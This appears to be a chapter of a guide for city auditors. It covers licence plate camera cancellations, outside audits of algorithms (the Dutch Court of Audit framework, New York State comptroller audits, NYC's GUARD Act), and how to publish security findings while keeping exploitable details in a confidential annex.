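A city should decide before launch what would make it suspend a system, and who can give the order at night. Reasonable triggers include a confirmed leak that staff can't stop, an unexplained change to the model, and an urgent flaw that the vendor won't fix.

Many US cities have recently dropped licence plate readers, but security flaws were rarely the main reason. The clearest security case is Mountain View, California, whose council voted unanimously in February 2026 to end its Flock contract. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) attributes the decision to unauthorised access. Boston's case involves both security and privacy, as officials found that camera data had gone to others despite assurances that it wouldn't, according to TechRadar's *Hackers found Flock cameras can track more than just cars*.

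That same month, Denver stopped using Flock after an intense public backlash, and it has since turned to a competitor, Axon. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* reports that the new arrangement has different rules on keeping data and sharing it with federal authorities. These rules mainly address privacy concerns and don't show that Axon's cameras are harder to break into. A city that changes vendors has to repeat the whole examination, including the review of accounts and sharing settings.

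The council in Lago Vista, Texas, voted unanimously to cancel its camera contract. Axios links the wave of cancellations to privacy fears and suspected police misuse, and gives no separate security reason for this town. A council can properly cancel a contract for political reasons even if the technology has no flaw. An auditor in another city therefore shouldn't treat a council's decision to cancel or keep its cameras as evidence of how secure they are.

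Ending a contract doesn't necessarily turn off the equipment. Verona, Wisconsin, voted to stop using three cameras, but Flock told city staff not to remove them, and a Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely, according to emails obtained by 404 Media. The city covered the cameras with black plastic bags. Workers in Dayton, Ohio, also covered all 72 fixed cameras there, which were already inactive. Fortune reports that this was done to reassure residents.

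Jalopnik's *Unsure With How To Cancel Service, City Officials Are Covering Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that Evanston, Illinois, had to cover its Flock cameras twice. Flock removed the first set, but the city later accused the company of reinstalling cameras without permission and collecting data. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter, and Flock removed the second set in early 2026.

Covering a camera with a bag blocks the lens but leaves its network connection, stored images and every user account in place. The example city should ask its vendor to cut the power or the data connection on a fixed date, then check that no new records arrive. It should close the accounts, revoke the keys, save the search logs and any records needed for open investigations, and get written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the rest. It also needs to ask which other agencies received copies, since the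 vendor won't be deleting those.

Cameras in neighbouring areas may still record local drivers after a city ends its own contract. The city of Newburgh, New York, voted in October to end its contract with Flock, but the neighbouring town of Newburgh still uses the company's cameras, according to the Institute for Justice.

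## Audits by bodies outside the department

Everyone who has examined the example city's systems so far works for the city or for a vendor it pays. A serious failure would embarrass the official who approved the chatbot, the staff who tested it and the manager who reads its weekly figures. Even if they are all honest, they have little reason to report that the tests were too easy. An outside auditor can examine both the systems and the city's own checks on them.

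### Who can audit a city

Powers differ from place to place, so the table gives only the usual position.

| Auditor | Access to information | Usual skills | Power over the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| City or state comptroller | A legal right to most city records | Finance, management and IT controls | Can publish, but the city can usually reject the advice |
| Court of audit | A legal right to government records | The same, sometimes with data scientists | Reports to the council or parliament |
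| Council committee | Public hearings, and in some cities orders to produce documents | Law and politics | Can change local laws and budgets |
| Police oversight board | Whatever local law grants, often policies and complaint files | Policing and civil rights | Usually advises |
| Hired specialists | Whatever the contract grants, up to source code and live attacks | Breaking into systems and testing models | None; they report to whoever hired them |

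A council can question people auditors rarely meet. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) covers a session on 5 October with representatives of four large AI companies. The NYC Public Advocate (2026), an elected watchdog, asked them which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against. Their answers may help councillors write laws, but councillors can't learn from a hearing whether the city's own chatbot leaks addresses.

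Police oversight often concerns whether officers follow the rules. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 55* (2025) requires the police to have a policy on facial recognition and provides for regular audits of compliance. An officer's search can comply with such a policy and still return the wrong face, so the city needs a separate test of the software. Oversight boards also need enough time to review contracts, and Berkeley's board had the Flock contract for only about a day before its meeting.

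Few local auditors have the skills to run technical tests. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), from the Dutch data protection regulator, found that council members doubted their own knowledge of AI and that only a few local audit bodies examined AI systems, and did so sporadically.

Hiring specialists fills the gap but causes other problems. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the same regulator noticed the government increasingly paid private agencies to investigate its own privacy violations. The regulator accepted that this was sometimes a step forward, but said it often duplicated work and caused confusion about which standards applied. It also worried about the agencies' access to sensitive personal data.

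The comptroller should therefore choose and pay the specialists, set the standard they apply, and use its legal powers to get them the records. If the benefits office hired the specialists, it could narrow the assignment or leave the report unpublished. The comptroller's right to city records may not cover the vendor's records, so the contract clause granting the right to test should name outside auditors as well as city staff.

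### The Dutch framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the central government's spending and performance, published a framework for auditing algorithms in January 2021. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) describes the framework's five parts. The questions below apply them to the example city's benefit risk score.

| Part | Question for the auditor | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
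| Governance and accountability | Who answers for the score, and what must the consultancy do? | The signed approval and the contract |
| Model and data | Does the model work as documented, on suitable data? | Recalculated scores and the training file |
| Privacy | Does the office have a legal basis and a real need for each field? | The privacy assessment and deletion dates |
| IT general controls | Who can open or change the model and its data? | The account list, the change log and a restored back-up |
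| Ethics | Does the score burden some groups unfairly, and can claimants contest it? | Mistaken checks by group, and appeal files |

*Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues in an auditors' journal, describes how they developed the framework. They found the part on models and data the hardest to write because most new techniques fall under it. For ethics, they started from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI and linked these to concrete risks in the other four parts, so an auditor can use the same evidence twice. With a field for neighbourhood, for example, an auditor can check both whether the addresses are current, which is a data question, and whether neighbourhood stands in for ethnic background, which is an ethical one.

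The court tried the framework on three algorithms, ranging from simple decision trees to neural networks for facial recognition. It found that a process usually involves several algorithms, used by different people at different stages, and therefore recommends teams with mixed skills. In the example city, an IT auditor might discover that too many people can edit the claims export, and a data specialist could then work out how much such edits could change the risk score.

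The framework is available as a spreadsheet that auditors can filter by topic, so even a small audit office could start using it. But it has no separate section on security, and most of the algorithms the court had seen by 2021 were fairly simple. An auditor who uses the framework on a chatbot should add tests for planted instructions and poisoned documents.

### The 2022 audit of nine algorithms

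In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) published the results of applying the framework to nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. It chose algorithms in current use for their impact on people and businesses and their risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a variety of policy fields and types of algorithm. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Main result |
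|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Judged whether applicants were medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checked benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents were likely | No check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checked whether foreign nationals were already registered | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
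| National Office for Identity Data | Assessed the quality of passport photographs | The same, and the office couldn't verify the assessments itself |
| Enterprise agency | Helped decide on Covid support for businesses | Weak IT general controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Helped award housing benefit | Weak IT general controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helped assess state pension applications | Weak IT general controls |

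Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The other three met all the basic requirements, so if knowing who has access was one of them, these six must be the ones that failed. The most widespread weakness was therefore unrelated to machine learning. Any of the six could have found it by listing the accounts and asking a manager to explain each name.

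The court picked high-risk algorithms, so its two-thirds failure rate can't be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms. High-stakes algorithms could still pass, and one of the three that did helped decide who could drive.

The Netherlands Court of Audit reported that the state secretary for digitisation took immediate action, but it found the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with the state secretary's intentions. The court could only urge the responsible minister to press the two organisations to address the risks. It surveyed government organisations about their AI in 2024, but their answers can't show whether the six have since fixed their access controls.

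The court also warned about switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An auditor who recommends suspending the example city's risk score should therefore examine the manual process that would replace it.

### New York City's two state audits

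The New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audits New York City as well as state agencies. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that his February 2023 audit found the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". The audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and examined four agencies: children's services, police, education and buildings. Agencies had to report certain uses of AI each year, but there were no citywide rules or guidance on how to use it.

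The Forum, a local newspaper, gives an example from the buildings department. Buildings over six storeys need a facade inspection every five years, and inspectors could use AI to look for defects in addition to any required hands-on inspection. The department did not require them to report using it. If one of these tools missed a certain kind of crack, the department couldn't have known which buildings to reinspect.

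The audit made three recommendations, which were to adopt a unified framework for AI, identify gaps in policy, and introduce policies to close them. On 27 August 2026 the comptroller published a follow-up, which found that the city had only partly implemented all three. According to Smart Cities Dive, the technology office had yet to finish:

- requirements for approving AI tools
- procedures to ensure the quality of data
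- monitoring of accuracy and bias
- a definition of acceptable use

The city had made some progress. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) lists preliminary guidance on generative AI, a citywide steering committee and the beginnings of a risk-assessment process. But some of the risk assessments were voluntary, and the technology office relied on agencies to report their own tools. DiNapoli said the city still had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

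Ray Legendre, a spokesman for the technology office, replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and pointed to a record number of tools in its annual report that March. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) also describes a record number of agencies taking part. This is some evidence of better reporting, although agencies may have had more tools to report. A longer list doesn't address the comptroller's criticism that the city had not finished its rules for approving and monitoring the tools.

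State agencies were not clearly ahead of the city. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that DiNapoli audited several of them and found that only the motor vehicles department had a policy requiring a review of AI risks. The policy had no specific procedures for enforcing it. The department disputed some findings but agreed to make changes. DiNapoli said he planned to propose a law requiring independent audits of AI systems.

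In another of his audits, the auditors looked for violations themselves. A New York City law regulates employers' use of AI in hiring, and the city agency that enforces it had received only two complaints about such tools during the period under review. Hoodline (2026) reports that the auditors identified at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance among the companies they examined. These cases were not proven violations, but they suggest that a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, since job applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer has used.

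### The GUARD Act

On 25 November 2025 the New York City Council (2025) approved three bills known together as the GUARD Act (Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure). *Local Laws of 2025* on intro.nyc lists all three as enacted.

| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Local Law 188 | An Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess tools before agencies use them, take complaints and carry out corrective action |
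| Local Law 193 | Basic standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI that affects the public |
| Local Law 195 | A public list of the AI systems the office has assessed before deployment |

New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) describes the standards as covering fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. None of these necessarily includes an attempt to break into a system, so a city that copies the law should explicitly add security testing. Otherwise, an evaluator could measure a chatbot's fairness in detail without ever sending it a planted instruction.

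The same announcement calls the office independent, but its independence depends on who appoints its director and whether it can demand information. New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, the 2024 version of the first bill, would have placed the office under the head of the technology department, with a director appointed by the mayor. The office would have analysed tools that agencies provided. The council then amended the bill, and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) shows that the version it passed by 48 votes to none gave the office the task of corrective action. Another city should also give its office the right to take data and software without waiting for agencies to offer them, and protect the director from dismissal over unwelcome findings.

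The technology office objected to the first version of the bill. Its representative, Alex Foard, warned in October 2024 testimony that the bill might unintentionally dismantle the risk-assessment process the office was already developing, and would give the new body some of the human rights commission's duties (citymeetings.nyc, *Feedback on Introduction 199 Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity*, 2024). The concern about overlap was reasonable. The objection about the risk-assessment process looks weaker now, because state auditors found that the process was still in development in April 2026, 18 months after the testimony.

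Critics from outside government thought the bills were too weak. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York civil rights group, asked for real enforcement authority (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Dario Maestro*, 2024). A year later he still objected that the bills contained no specific audit criteria (Route Fifty, *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*, 2025). Without such criteria, two auditors could examine the same system and disagree about whether it passed. John Paul Farmer, a former city technology chief, was instead concerned about whether reviews would be fast enough for agencies and flexible enough to allow trials of low-risk tools. A triage score would help with both by reserving the slow reviews for systems that could do serious harm.

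The law required the city to create the office by June 2026. In August, City Hall told reporters that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions, but Route Fifty had found no further announcement about the office's work by early September. Six people could complete about 70 assessments a year if each assessment took one person four weeks and nobody spent time on complaints, public comments or repairs.

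Earlier efforts in New York were slow or short-lived. A task force set up in 2018 took almost a year to hold its first public meeting. The mayor later created a post for an algorithms officer, which the city cut in 2022 under his successor. An office created by law is harder to abolish, but a mayor can still leave it short of staff. The New York City Department of Investigation, which looks into corruption and waste in city government, says its budgeted staff fell from 588 in the 2020 financial year to 444 in the 2027 plan, a drop of 24 percent.

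### What outside audits miss

The state's first audit of New York City covered a period ending in November 2022, and the follow-up described conditions as of April 2026. The MyCity chatbot was launched and withdrawn between those dates, and the city comptroller examined it only after it had been giving advice for about two years. Auditors can reduce this delay by reviewing the test plan for a high-risk system before launch. They should comment on the plan but not approve the system, because they would then have to audit their own decision later.

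Outside auditors also examine only a few systems. The Dutch court of audit did not include the probation service's faulty OxRec software among its nine algorithms, although the software was already in use. The justice inspectorate found the errors years later, in a study of government algorithms that DutchNews.nl says followed scandals over childcare benefits and student loans. Suppose the example city has 30 systems, four of them with serious hidden faults. An auditor who picks three at random has about a 36 percent chance of including at least one faulty system. Choosing by triage score should improve the odds, as long as the auditor also includes a low-scoring system at random.

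Many auditors review documents but never test the system itself. An audit of governance can show that an agency lacks a testing policy without showing whether a particular model works. The 2023 state audit covered four agencies, including children's services. *The Race to Regulate* (Kring-Schreifels, 2026) describes that agency's model, which uses 279 variables to score families by the risk of severe harm to a child. It cites a digital rights group that found it unclear what auditing and testing the model had undergone.

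An auditor can examine the system more directly by repeating the checks that the department says it performs. If the policy is to close accounts on a person's last day, the auditor picks 25 people who have left and looks up their accounts. Finding none open is reassuring, but up to about 11 percent of all leavers could still have an open account, so a large department needs a bigger sample or a full comparison. The auditor can also ask an administrator to produce the account list during the visit, which leaves no time to tidy it. For a system with a full triage score, the hired specialists should then try to extract an invented resident's record.

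Even a well-tested finding may change little. New York's technology office rejected the MyCity audit's advice, and the Dutch court could not order the police to check their forecasts for bias. Auditors often lack the power to order repairs, with good reason, because using it would make them partly responsible for running the service. The council can add pressure by requiring the department to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with a named official and a deadline. If a serious weakness is still unfixed after the deadline, the council can withhold money for expanding the system.

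Publishing audit findings can be effective even when the auditor has no power to enforce them, as the Dutch state secretary's quick response suggests. It works best when newspapers can easily explain the finding. For example, a finding that six organisations don't know who has access is harder to dismiss than a complaint about the maturity of a governance framework.

### Publishing findings without helping attackers

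An audit that describes an unfixed weakness in detail could help someone exploit it. Keeping the whole audit secret would protect residents, but it would also protect a negligent department. The auditor can publish a report and put the details that could help an attacker in a confidential annex.

| Weakness | Public report | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of former staff | Twelve of 231 accounts belonged to people who had left; the city has closed them | Names, last logins and what each account could open |
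| Assistant sends out personal details | Testers obtained an invented resident's details in 2 of 300 attempts; the city has switched off automatic sending | The text of the attacks, the model version and the settings |
| Exposed camera page | Outsiders could view images from nine cameras for up to six weeks; the city has blocked access | Network addresses, software versions and how testers found the page |

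The public version tells residents what could have happened to them and whether the danger has passed. If other cities may still have the same weakness, it leaves out the product version and method, even after the repair. The auditor should warn the vendor and, through it, those cities before releasing more details.

The auditor should tell the department about a dangerous weakness on the day it is discovered, agree a deadline for the repair, and check the repair before publishing. If someone has already used the weakness, the people affected need to know at once, even if the full report takes months. If the department misses the deadline without a good reason, the auditor can publish that a named service has a serious unrepaired weakness and that the city missed the agreed deadline. Because this shows attackers where to look, the auditor should first press the city to switch off the exposed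 function.

Departments may use security as an excuse to remove embarrassing material. The New York City Council's law on annual algorithm reports forbids agencies from disclosing information that would break another law, endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation. These limits are sensible, but "public safety" can cover almost anything a police department does. For each proposed deletion, the auditor should ask what an attacker could do with the sentence that he couldn't do without it. The number of officers who searched for a partner's car, for example, might embarrass the department but wouldn't help an attacker. The auditor should make the final decision on each deletion and state in the public report how many findings appear only in the annex.

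The 2022 Dutch audit is a reasonable model. It named the organisations with weak IT general controls, which might have drawn some attackers' attention, but its published summary did not identify any accounts or explain how to get into the systems.

The annex needs protection because it lists the city's weaknesses in one place. The auditor should store it outside the network it describes, record who has read it, and ask a lawyer beforehand whether the public records law would require its release.
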